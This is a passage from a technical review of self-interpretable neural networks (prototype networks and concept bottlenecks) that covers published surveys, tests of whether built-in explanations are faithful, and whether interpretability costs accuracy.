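Two surveys of prototype networks report their searches in enough detail to show how selection affects the results. Elhadri and colleagues started from the 1,395 papers published between 2019 and 2025 that cite ProtoPNet. They kept 53 from 17 leading venues: 45 methods papers, 3 analyses and 5 surveys. Forty-two are about images and two are about text.

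Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, searched four databases for prototype methods in medical imaging. They found 1,827 records and included 486 studies, the latest from November 2026. Unlike Elhadri and colleagues, they selected papers by mechanism. A memory bank or a codebook counts as a set of prototypes if training uses it for comparison, whatever its developers call it. They excluded several studies that used prototypes in name only or added them after training.

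| Survey | Papers selected | Organized by |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Leading venues plus other influential works | Form of explanation |
| Gao and colleagues | Work on language models and related designs up to late 2025 | Design principle |
| Poeta and colleagues | Leading venues from 2017 to July 2023, plus works they cite | Type of concept, type of explanation and use in training |
| Knab and colleagues | More than 100 works on concept bottlenecks | Module of the model |
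| Elhadri and colleagues | 53 papers that cite ProtoPNet | Open challenge |
| Le and colleagues | 486 medical imaging studies, 101 of them in detail | How a model represents, learns and uses prototypes |

The two prototype surveys show opposite publication trends. Elhadri and colleagues found that publications increased until 2023 and then declined. The reasons they suggest include gaps in their search and difficult open problems that may have slowed research. Le and colleagues counted 42 medical studies in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 129 in 2025. Both trends may be real, because many medical studies apply an existing design to new data and would seldom appear at the venues that Elhadri and colleagues searched. Of the 434 medical studies on classification or outlining structures in images, only 49 met Le and colleagues' criteria for a new and well-tested design.

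Le and colleagues analyzed a core of 101 papers in detail: those 49 studies and 52 on less common tasks. Only 26 of the 101 explain predictions by pointing to parts or cases, and only 4 of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful, so even developers of new designs rarely test faithfulness. In many of the other 75, prototypes serve a different purpose, such as learning from a few labeled scans. We can't tell from this core how common explanations are in medical prototype research overall, because explanatory prototypes are mostly used for classification and the core includes just 22 of the 234 classification studies.

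Ji and colleagues and Gao and colleagues don't report how many papers they screened or rejected. Their surveys are useful for learning which designs exist, but readers can't tell from them how common a design is, or whether a missing family is missing from the literature too or only from the survey. Poeta and colleagues documented their search carefully, but it ended in July 2023, and Knab and colleagues count 83 papers from 2024 and 2025 among the roughly 100 concept bottleneck papers they reviewed.

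### Which problems remain open?

The surveys agree most on the problem of evaluation. Ji and colleagues object that current tests usually measure only one property, such as stability or faithfulness, and call for benchmarks that combine several. Gao and colleagues add that sparsity and modularity are poor substitutes for measuring whether people understand a model, since a sparse unit can still respond to several unrelated things. Elhadri and colleagues found no consensus on how to judge prototype explanations. They describe tests with experts on real tasks as the best method, though researchers rarely run them because of the cost.

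The other problems depend on the type of model. For language models, Gao and colleagues emphasize scale and the cost of training. For concept bottlenecks, Knab and colleagues say the central difficulties are finding a suitable list of concepts and keeping it short without losing information needed for the prediction. Ji and colleagues also want designs that can explain predictions from several kinds of data at once, such as a scan and a patient's record.

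Elhadri and colleagues give the most specific list, with four groups of challenges. The first concerns how prototypes are defined. Researchers often define a prototype as a part of the image that people can name, but this doesn't settle how large the part should be, because a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing. The second is methodological. Researchers have no agreed tests, and training the same network twice can produce different prototypes. The third is generalization. PIP-Net, for example, records whether a prototype is present but not how often it occurs, so it would treat one lung nodule and five similar ones alike. Most prototype networks also take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels and a tissue slide can have billions.

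The fourth group is safety and practical use, and no paper in their collection offered a solution for it. One risk is that a network learns a shortcut. For example, a PIP-Net for skin lesions learned prototypes of colored patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor could spot this fault by looking at the prototypes, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that suitable interfaces for this are lacking.

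Both broad surveys recommend combining self-interpretable networks with post-hoc methods. Ji and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to examine opaque encoders. They also suggest testing these tools on additive models, whose contributions are known exactly, to check whether the tools recover those contributions.

### A common mathematical description

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as any function that assigns each input a value between 0 and 1. It calls a model a bottleneck model if the prediction head receives the same concept values that the reader sees, and an embedding model if the head receives a representation from which those values are calculated. Bottleneck models are the special case of embedding models in which the representation and the displayed values are identical.

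This distinction cuts across the usual families:

| Head receives the displayed value | Head receives another representation |
|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues' models that pass on probabilities | Koh and colleagues' models that pass on logits |
| ProtoTree | ProtoPNet |
| PIP-Net | Concept embedding models |

The difference between the value a model displays and the value its head receives is minor for logits, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. It matters for concept embedding models, because many different vectors can produce the same probability. A list of families doesn't show which models hide information in this way. But comparing the two values doesn't detect leakage. They were identical in the "has wings" model that leaked the species.

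The framework also covers post-hoc methods that look for concepts in a trained network. An encoder turns the network's internal representation into concept values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the representation from them. Kůr and colleagues prove that

loss of information ≤ change in prediction ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the head's output can change per unit of change in the representation. The loss of information is the smallest error that any head could achieve when predicting the original output from the concepts alone. If the typical reconstruction error is 0.1 and L is 3, the concepts contain enough information to reproduce the original output with a typical error of at most 0.3.

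They prove a related result about contributions. If the decoder and the head together are linear apart from a constant, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the prediction from the rebuilt representation, and three common ways of calculating them agree. Otherwise, the contributions may not add up and the three methods may disagree. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals 1 at the input (1, 1). Removing either concept lowers the output to 0, so each seems to contribute 1, for a total of 2. Adding either concept to an empty input leaves the output at 0, so each seems to contribute nothing. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the size of such discrepancies that depends on how strongly the function curves.

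These guarantees concern how much information the concepts contain, not what they mean. One can reconstruct a₁ and a₂ perfectly from the meaningless mixtures a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, so these mixtures would satisfy the bounds with zero error.

### Diagrams of the computation

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) adapts a notation from physics to draw interpretable networks. A circle stands for an array of numbers, and each line leaving it stands for one dimension of the array. Joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Each diagram translates directly into a line of code.

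Barbiero divides a network into a backbone that processes the raw input, a step that produces concepts and a step that combines them into a prediction. This allows a designer to choose the last two steps separately. The concepts can come from a weighted sum or from comparisons with prototypes, and the prediction can come from another weighted sum, from one curve per concept or from a choice among several linear models. A hybrid such as a concept model with prototypes then needs no category of its own. (A separate theory from 2026, the Standard Interpretable Model, tries to derive such designs from general principles.)

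The diagrams also show similarities that are not obvious from the methods' names. A concept bottleneck and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder both multiply the representation by a matrix and apply a simple function. But the bottleneck learns from concept labels, while the autoencoder learns without them, so people have to interpret its units afterwards.

Barbiero's largest example is Steerling-8B, whose main operations fit into 33 lines of code. One line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state to calculate the remainder, and the next adds them back, so the hidden state changes only if someone alters a concept in between.

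The notation is exact for multiplication and addition, but operations such as keeping only the strongest concepts need additional symbols, and diagrams of large models become unwieldy. The notation also leaves out the training objective, so a bottleneck trained on expert labels and one trained on CLIP's scores can have the same diagram, even if only one detects red eyes. Knab and colleagues' scheme would distinguish the two, because it records how a model learned to detect its concepts.

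## How can one test whether a built-in explanation is faithful?

The most direct test is to change something in the input or the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. These tests are needed because a self-interpretable network's design guarantees little about its explanations beyond the arithmetic of the last step. Results so far are mixed. On the best-known benchmark across model types, two built-in explanations ranked the parts of a bird better than most post-hoc methods, while ProtoPNet's explanations did worse than a random ranking.

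### The argument from construction

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, make the case that these models are faithful by construction. A post-hoc explanation e is a separate function from the model f, so the two can differ. In a prototype network the explanation is the model, e = f, and they therefore consider the correctness of its reasoning process "fulfilled by design". The argument has three steps:

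1. The network computes its prediction from the displayed units.
2. The display gives each unit's value and its contribution to the prediction.
3. The display therefore gives the reason for the prediction.

The first step fails if the network has a side channel or if the head receives something other than the displayed value, as in concept embedding models. The second step is sound for a weighted sum because anyone can redo the addition.

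The third step is the weakest, because the sum would be the same if a unit named "red eye" responded to water. Nauta and Seifert make one exception to their argument, for the picture that shows what a prototype stands for. They also acknowledge that these networks deliberately leave the encoder's calculations out of the explanation. Ji and colleagues similarly caution that, for images, many networks compute exact contributions for a few internal feature maps but only approximate the contributions of pixels.

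*FaCT* computes each concept's contribution exactly, down to the pixels, but it still introduces a separate measure of whether each concept shows the same thing in different images.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of them supported their method only with examples that looked convincing. Some papers skipped measurements on the grounds that their model was inherently interpretable.

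### Ground rules for a test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's computation unless they already understand that computation. Comparing an explanation with ones that people have marked as correct doesn't help either, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should often look wrong.

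They also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests rest on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorse:

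- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The first assumption is especially doubtful for self-interpretable networks. If every western grebe in the data has both a red eye and a white neck, one network can rely on the eye and another on the neck, yet both can make the same predictions. Faithful explanations of the two networks would differ.

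### Removing or keeping the cited parts

If an explanation identifies the parts of an input that the model relied on, removing them should change the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. The second check is a weak test of a rationale model's predictor, which only ever receives the selected words and so passes even if the selection encodes the label.

A finer test removes one part at a time and compares the effects with the explanation's ranking. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use the score

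½ + ½ρ, where ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of parts, and d is the difference between a part's two ranks, one by stated importance and one by the actual fall in the class score. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0.5 on average for a random ranking. In this invented example, the explanation overrates the tail:

| Part | Stated importance | Rank | Fall in score when removed | Rank |
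|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.40 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Wings | 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Beak | 0.20 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0.10 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Feet | 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

The tail and the beak are each two ranks off, so Σd² = 8, ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, and the score is 0.8.

The test treats the parts as independent. If a network can recognize a species by either its beak or its tail, removing just one doesn't change the prediction, so an explanation that correctly cites both would score badly. Repeated parts cause a similar problem for prototype networks. Nauta and Seifert point out that a prototype for a car tire still matches after someone masks one of four tires, so a tester has to remove every patch that matches the prototype well.

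### Unnatural inputs

Removal tests share LIME's weakness. If a tester blacks out the beak, the class score may fall because the patch is unfamiliar to the network, not because the beak is missing. None of the usual remedies fully solves this. Retraining the network on photographs with patches removed makes them familiar, but the test then examines a different network. Filling the hole with generated pixels looks more natural but doesn't exactly reproduce the training data. Nauta and colleagues also cite evidence that a mask's shape can reveal the class. For example, a hole shaped like a long neck still shows that the bird had one.

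A cleaner solution is to include the altered inputs in training from the start, as Hesse and colleagues do. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition requires the same and also applies to concept units. A tester should set a unit only to values within the range it takes in practice. If a unit varies between 0.2 and 0.9, its effect at 5 is irrelevant to real predictions.

### Changing a unit, or what it should detect

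Another check is to scramble the built-in explanation and rerun the rest of the network, as Jain and Wallace did with attention weights. If the output changes, the scrambled values have some effect on it, but the explanation may still misstate how large that effect is.

With a linear head, changing the input image and checking whether a unit responds is more informative than changing the unit by hand, because the output always changes by the weight times the change in the unit. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) ran six concept bottleneck models on synthetic images of birds in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in 28 to 34 percent of cases, which is below chance, and the absence of the old one in 50 to 61 percent. Five of the six had predicted 95 or 96 percent of concepts correctly on ordinary photographs.

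The models probably erred because they had memorized each species' usual attributes, though the synthetic style of the images may also account for some of the errors. Either way, concept accuracy on familiar species had not revealed the problem.

Alshami and colleagues also deleted concepts from the bottleneck one by one, starting with the ones whose removal lowers the correct class's score most. In bird classification, accuracy fell fastest in models that pass on only a "yes" or "no" for each concept and slowest in concept embedding models. The test measures how widely a model spreads its evidence across concepts, but not whether the concepts match their names.

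### Comparison with a known answer

Researchers can also generate data by a rule they choose and check whether the explanation recovers that rule. This works only if the network has learned the rule, so the network's accuracy should be nearly perfect. Even then, several sets of features may each be enough to identify a class, and an explanation that cites any of them could be right.

A weaker version of this test uses real photographs. People outline the bird's beak, and the tester measures what share of a heat map for the "beak" concept falls inside the outline. Concept bottleneck models don't produce such maps, so Alshami and colleagues made some with three post-hoc tools. On birds, the average share was 26 to 40 percent with Grad-CAM, 53 to 68 percent with Guided Grad-CAM and 22 to 29 percent with a method that multiplies each input by its gradient.

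The ranking of the models also changed with the tool. The minimal bottleneck proposed by Almudévar and colleagues came last with Grad-CAM but tied for first with the gradient method. The test of the built-in explanation therefore depends on a post-hoc tool that may itself be unfaithful. Scores were much lower on two datasets of objects with labeled parts, at most 23 percent with any tool. But many of those parts are small, and a map spread evenly over the image would put little of its total inside any one of them.

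### Stability under small changes

Stability tests alter an input slightly and compare the explanations before and after the change. The tester should first confirm that the prediction has stayed about the same, since a different prediction calls for a different explanation. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which researchers cropped or rotated photographs. ProtoPNet matched the altered photographs with different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree followed the same path through its tree.

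An unstable explanation is suspect, but a stable one can also be wrong, for example if its coefficients never change. Hesse and colleagues add that an explanation's stability depends largely on the model's stability. If a small change to the input makes the network compute the same answer in a different way, a faithful explanation should change too.

### FunnyBirds

Hesse and colleagues built a dataset to improve removal tests. It contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a part such as the beak, the computer renders the same bird again without it, which leaves no hole or black patch. Half of the training images had a random number of parts removed, and for those images any species that fit the remaining parts counted as correct.

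They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods on three properties. *Completeness* measures whether the cited parts are enough for the prediction and necessary for it, without unimportant parts among them. *Correctness* is the ranking score from the worked example. *Contrastivity* measures whether explanations for two species point to the parts that belong to each. The table shows six of the combinations:

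| Explanation | Type | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos network | Built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| RISE on a vision transformer | Post-hoc | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| RISE on ResNet-50 | Post-hoc | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | Post-hoc | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

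BagNet applies a linear classifier to small patches of the image, so its heat map shows each patch's own evidence. It had the best average over the three properties, but RISE had the highest correctness score. RISE is a post-hoc method that hides random regions of the image and records the effect, much as the test itself does. It did far worse on ResNet-50, so the choice of network matters as much as the choice of method. On ResNet-50, the B-cos network scored 0.69, higher than every post-hoc method tested. FunnyBirds is still used, and *ConEx* (2026), a newer post-hoc method, reached 0.64 with a ResNet.

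A correctness score of 0.69 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.38. Although B-cos contributions add up exactly to the output, they only roughly predict the effect of removing a part. This fits the small B-cos example, where removing a feature with zero contribution raised the output.

ProtoPNet's 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts it rated as more important tended to matter less. The way the evidence is displayed may explain this, because Hesse and colleagues attributed a prototype's evidence to whatever lay inside its rectangle. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as their prototype. About 26 percent touched no part, and 18.5 percent covered four or five parts. The score is therefore strong evidence against the explanation a reader sees, but not against the calculation behind it.

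### The Co-12 properties

Faithfulness is only one quality of an explanation. Nauta and colleagues collected twelve, all beginning with "co", to encourage researchers to measure more than one or two:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model |
| Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behavior |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
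| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this outcome from others |
| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand |
| Compactness | It is short |
| Composition | Its format is clear |
| Confidence | It states how certain it is |
| Context | It suits the user's needs |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know |
| Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

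Faithfulness corresponds to correctness, and plausibility to coherence. The properties can conflict. For example, an explanation that showed every calculation would be complete but far too long to read.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures based on this list. The measures cover completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness. Correctness is missing, although noise added outside the highlighted region tested whether the display had left out relevant pixels. The table gives the results for accuracy and compactness:

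| Network | Bird accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per bird photograph | Car accuracy | Active per car photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 82.6% | 1,198 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 83.3% | 170 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 85.8% | 69 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets, and Schlinge and colleagues consider it the most interpretable. Its prototypes were the most stable under changes in brightness, color and sharpness, though its training rewards that stability. Its displays were also the most robust to the noise. But in all three networks, a typical prototype responded to several different parts of the bird across the test photographs.

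The count of active prototypes overstates PIP-Net's advantage. A prototype counts as active if its similarity exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity in the photograph. ProtoPNet's similarity score falls slowly with distance, so even poor matches count. Most active prototypes don't influence the predicted species, because 99.3 percent of the weights between prototypes and species are zero in both networks, which leaves each with about 14 prototypes per species on average. On a simpler set of animal photographs, PIP-Net had more active prototypes per image (71) than ProtoPNet (16) or ProtoPool (3).

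Schlinge and colleagues also trained all three networks the same way, which made the comparison fairer but lowered accuracy on birds and cars by roughly 5 to 10 points compared with the original papers. PIP-Net, for example, normally uses a 28 by 28 grid of positions but had only a 7 by 7 grid here. The ranking might differ for networks trained as their designers intended.

### What a common test would need

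Results from different families can rarely be compared because their explanations take different forms. A B-cos network rates pixels, a prototype network displays rectangles, and a concept bottleneck lists properties. To compare them, Hesse and colleagues had to convert each type into ratings of bird parts, and they warn that there may be no single correct way to do this.

Measures of the same property can also disagree. Alshami and colleagues used two methods to check whether units learned without concept labels each respond to a single thing. The first had a vision-language model describe the image regions that activated a unit, and it indicated that the units in every model responded to many things. The second grouped the regions by visual similarity and indicated that most units responded to one thing. Alshami and colleagues prefer the second method because it agrees with earlier user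 studies, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's rules such agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The same test could be applied to all these explanations by comparing the change in output each one predicts with the actual change. This is the agreement condition in Madsen and colleagues' definition. Suppose the tester removes a grebe's white neck from the image. A concept bottleneck's explanation implies that the score will fall by the neck unit's contribution, perhaps 1.2. If the score falls by 2.0, the explanation is off by 0.8, whether the error comes from the encoder, the unit's name or a side channel. A heat map of exact contributions also implies a specific number. A rationale model's explanation implies that the score won't change if the neck lies outside the selected region. ProtoPNet's explanation is harder to convert into a prediction, because it doesn't show how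 far a similarity would fall without the neck.

The networks would have to share an encoder and training data that includes the altered images. The test should also combine changes to several parts, since removing one part at a time misses cases where either the beak or the tail is enough for the prediction. The average error for each task and kind of change would give the graded measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for.

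FunnyBirds comes closest to such a test, but its bird images are much simpler than real photographs, and text has no parts that a tester can remove as cleanly. Training on altered inputs also produces a new network, so a good result would not show that the explanations of a model already in use are faithful.

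## Does self-interpretation cost accuracy?

How much accuracy a self-interpretable model loses depends mainly on the data. On tabular data, interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. On photographs, concept models with strong encoders come within a few percentage points of ordinary classifiers. On text, models that predict only from named concepts do far worse, and the designs that close the gap rely on information that doesn't correspond to any named concept.

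### Two positions

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Restricting a set of models can only lower the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the larger set includes every model in the smaller one. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the existence of a trade-off contentious.

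Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, with a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses. Both had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, but Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods do no better than interpretable ones on the same task.

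Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error is close to the lowest:

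error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ,

where θ is a small margin. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If many different models are almost equally accurate, some of them are probably readable.

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) describe conditions under which the Rashomon set provably contains a simple model. Their proof treats each model as a point, with similar models close together. It assumes that the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ and that every complex model has a simple model within a distance of δ. The complex model at the center of the ball then has a simple neighbor inside the ball, and therefore inside the Rashomon set. If the set contains several separate balls, it contains several simple models.

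Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. If the best possible model is right 80 percent of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 loans has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a test may well rank it below a model that is right 79 percent of the time. Noise also makes complex models generalize poorly, which leads developers to choose simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models is nearly as accurate as the best one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculated this share on 19 datasets, for decision trees and linear models only, and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

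### From tables to images and text

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label isn't random, and she acknowledges that very complex networks dominate both vision and language. However, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), large Rashomon sets also tend to occur when the classes lie far apart, as well as when data are noisy. A strong encoder may separate bird species so well that many different heads can distinguish them.

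The argument also requires simple models that approximate the complex ones, and no short rule over pixels approximates a good bird classifier. For a self-interpretable image network, the argument therefore supports at most a readable head. It gives no reason to expect the units feeding the head to match their names, and most failures of concept and prototype networks have come from those units.

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for explanations. Breiman pointed out that two statisticians can fit the same data equally well and draw different conclusions about how nature works. A readable model from the set shows how it makes its own predictions, but an equally accurate model may reach its predictions differently.

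### Four causes of lower accuracy

The simplest cause is a missing concept. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, which all share the concept "tops". Suppose a dataset contains these three garments and trousers in equal numbers, and "tops" is the only concept on the list:

| Garment | Tops | Best possible prediction |
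|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | yes | shirt |
| Pullover | yes | shirt |
| Shirt | yes | shirt |
| Trousers | no | trousers |

The head receives the same "yes" for three garments, so it has to give them the same answer. It can classify only the trousers and one of the other garments correctly, which limits its accuracy to 50 percent, however good the encoder is. A second concept, "long sleeves", would separate the T-shirts and raise the limit to 75 percent.

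Even when the concepts fully determine the answer, a model can also be inaccurate because the head, which predicts the answer from the concepts, is too simple. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) trained models to add two handwritten digits. The digits determine the sum, but models with a linear head were very inaccurate when they had to rely on the digits alone.

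In other cases a good readable model exists, but training fails to find it. Rudin notes that finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard in the worst case, and that common shortcuts may use 200 conditions where five would do. Debot and Marra found a similar failure in the Concept Memory Reasoner, a network that learns logical rules over concepts. Its rules can express addition, but it did not learn to add the digits from the concepts. After they changed how it learns rules, it was almost perfectly accurate using only the concepts.

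The last cause is compute. Some readable designs, such as weight-sparse transformers, need far more compute than ordinary networks of the same ability, so a developer with a fixed budget has to train a smaller model or train it for less time, which lowers accuracy. Comparisons between models with equal numbers of parameters don't show this loss.

### Regaining accuracy through a side channel

A side channel can supply information that the concepts lack. In the clothing example, a few unnamed numbers could describe collars and sleeves and raise the accuracy from 50 percent to nearly 100, but the explanation for every shirt would still be "tops: yes". A choice between rules can also act as a side channel. The Concept Memory Reasoner selects one of its learned rules for each image, and a person can read the rule but not the reason for selecting it.

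Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel in three steps:

1. They record the label that the model predicts for each input.
2. They replace the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the input, such as their overall distribution in the training data, and predict again.
3. They calculate the share of inputs for which the label stays the same.

The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of test images that keep their label. If 600 of 1,000 images do, the score is 60 percent, and a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true value within about 4 points of that with 95 percent confidence.

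The score is easy to understand, but it can be too high when one label is common. If a model answers "no" for 90 percent of patients and always answers "no" without its side channel, it scores 90 percent even though its concepts never affect the answer. The score is also reliable only if the concept units carry just their named concepts, since a model that leaks other information through them could score 100 percent.

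Debot and Marra tested five designs on celebrity photographs and on the digit task. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts were sufficient and the head could have used them. Ordinary training does not discourage this, so they add a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. The penalty's weight determines how much accuracy the developer gives up.

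The loss of accuracy can be small. For predicting whether a celebrity is young, the most accurate linear model reached 84.94 percent without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. The penalty also changed the model's largest weights, many of which had belonged to unnamed units, so that they belonged mostly to concepts such as gray hair. Correcting concepts improved the predictions more with the penalty than without it. The dropout method of Kalampalikis and colleagues also raised the independence score, but only as far as it could without reducing accuracy.

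On digit addition, no penalty weight made the linear models both accurate and independent of the side channel. They either relied on it almost entirely or were very inaccurate. A small neural network used as the head could add the digits from the concepts alone, but a person can't follow its calculation.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make the boldest claim in this debate, that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how well each word applies to an input, and limited time to reason. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three requirements:

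- Its concept values rise and fall in the same direction as the user's own judgments.
- Its prediction changes only when a concept changes.
- Its head belongs to a family of functions that the user can work through, such as weighted sums.

They concede that these requirements can cost accuracy. Their starting point is the inequality

I(label; prediction) ≤ I(label; concepts) ≤ I(label; input),

where I is mutual information. In the clothing example, the photograph determines the garment and so provides 2 bits about the label, while "tops" provides only 0.81 bits. A head that is too simple loses some of those as well.

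Their solution is to add a residual r, an unrestricted network that supplies the missing information:

score = F(concepts) + r(input).

The interpretable model F is trained as if the residual r didn't exist, and r then learns to correct the errors that remain. Switching r off therefore leaves exactly the model that training without a residual would have produced. Barbiero and colleagues call this *isolation*. They also want *consistency*, meaning that correcting a concept should change the full score by the same amount as it changes F's score.

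They prove several results about the three requirements, but the claim about the trade-off rests on this construction, not on a theorem. The sum F + r can match any opaque model g, since r can learn g − F. But the full model breaks the second requirement, because r can change the prediction while every concept stays the same. If F gives a T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt 2 points each and r adds 1.5 for the shirt, the concepts explain the 2 points that all three garments share, and the choice of the shirt comes entirely from r. The interpretable model, F, is therefore different from the accurate model, F + r, although the second contains the first.

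The construction is still useful because isolating the residual prevents it from making predictions that the concepts could have made, as an ordinary residual can. Readers can also see exactly how much of each score comes from the concepts.

The main experiment compared small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The model without a residual had more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model, or at least 3.3 more bits of uncertainty per token. The model with an isolated residual closed most of this gap and had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. Switching off its residual raised perplexity to about the level of the model without one, so almost all the recovered accuracy came from the residual, which the concepts don't explain.

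According to the paper's abstract, such models match equivalent opaque ones, which is a stronger claim than closing most of a gap. The model with the isolated residual was also larger, with 6.02 million parameters compared with 4.21 million for the opaque one. The evidence that concepts control the model's output is better. Changing a concept affected the next token about twice as much as it did in a model with an unrestricted residual, and the effect was the same with the residual on or off.

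Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B. They compared the directions in which its hidden state can change with those in which its named concepts change, and found that about 500 of the 33,732 named concepts accounted for more than 90 percent of the hidden state's directions. But they left the unnamed concepts out of this calculation, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute to a prediction. The result also needs a comparison with random directions, because 500 of those might cover a large part of the same space.

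### Comparisons with opaque models

Recent results on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) tested an interpretable network built with a sparse autoencoder on seven datasets. On average it did no worse than an ordinary, opaque network, with an F1 score of 0.809 against 0.806. Logistic regression, a linear model, averaged 0.580. The best opaque model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It averaged 0.827 and beat the interpretable network on six of the seven datasets, by 0.942 to 0.878 on one of them.

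*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that an additive model with smooth curves performed slightly worse than a black box. The additive model scored 0.900 and the black box 0.917 on the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper considers this a real loss and favors keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, because a predictor built from the explanations performed nearly as well as the black box on the paper's datasets. This shows that the explanations contain most of the information needed to predict, though they may still misstate how the black box computed its answer.

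For images, Tapli and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary linear classifiers on the same encoder, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The table gives accuracy on photographs from 100 classes. The concept models differ by row in which vision-language model supplied the concept values for training.

| Encoder | Ordinary classifier | Best concept model | Worst concept model |
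|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 85.56% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 93.56% |

The best concept models lost between 0.4 and 1.2 points of accuracy. With ResNet-50, using a different source of concept values changed accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the bottleneck reduced it in the best case. The gap was much larger on photographs of 365 kinds of places, where the concept model scored 35.44 percent and the ordinary classifier scored 47.33 percent.

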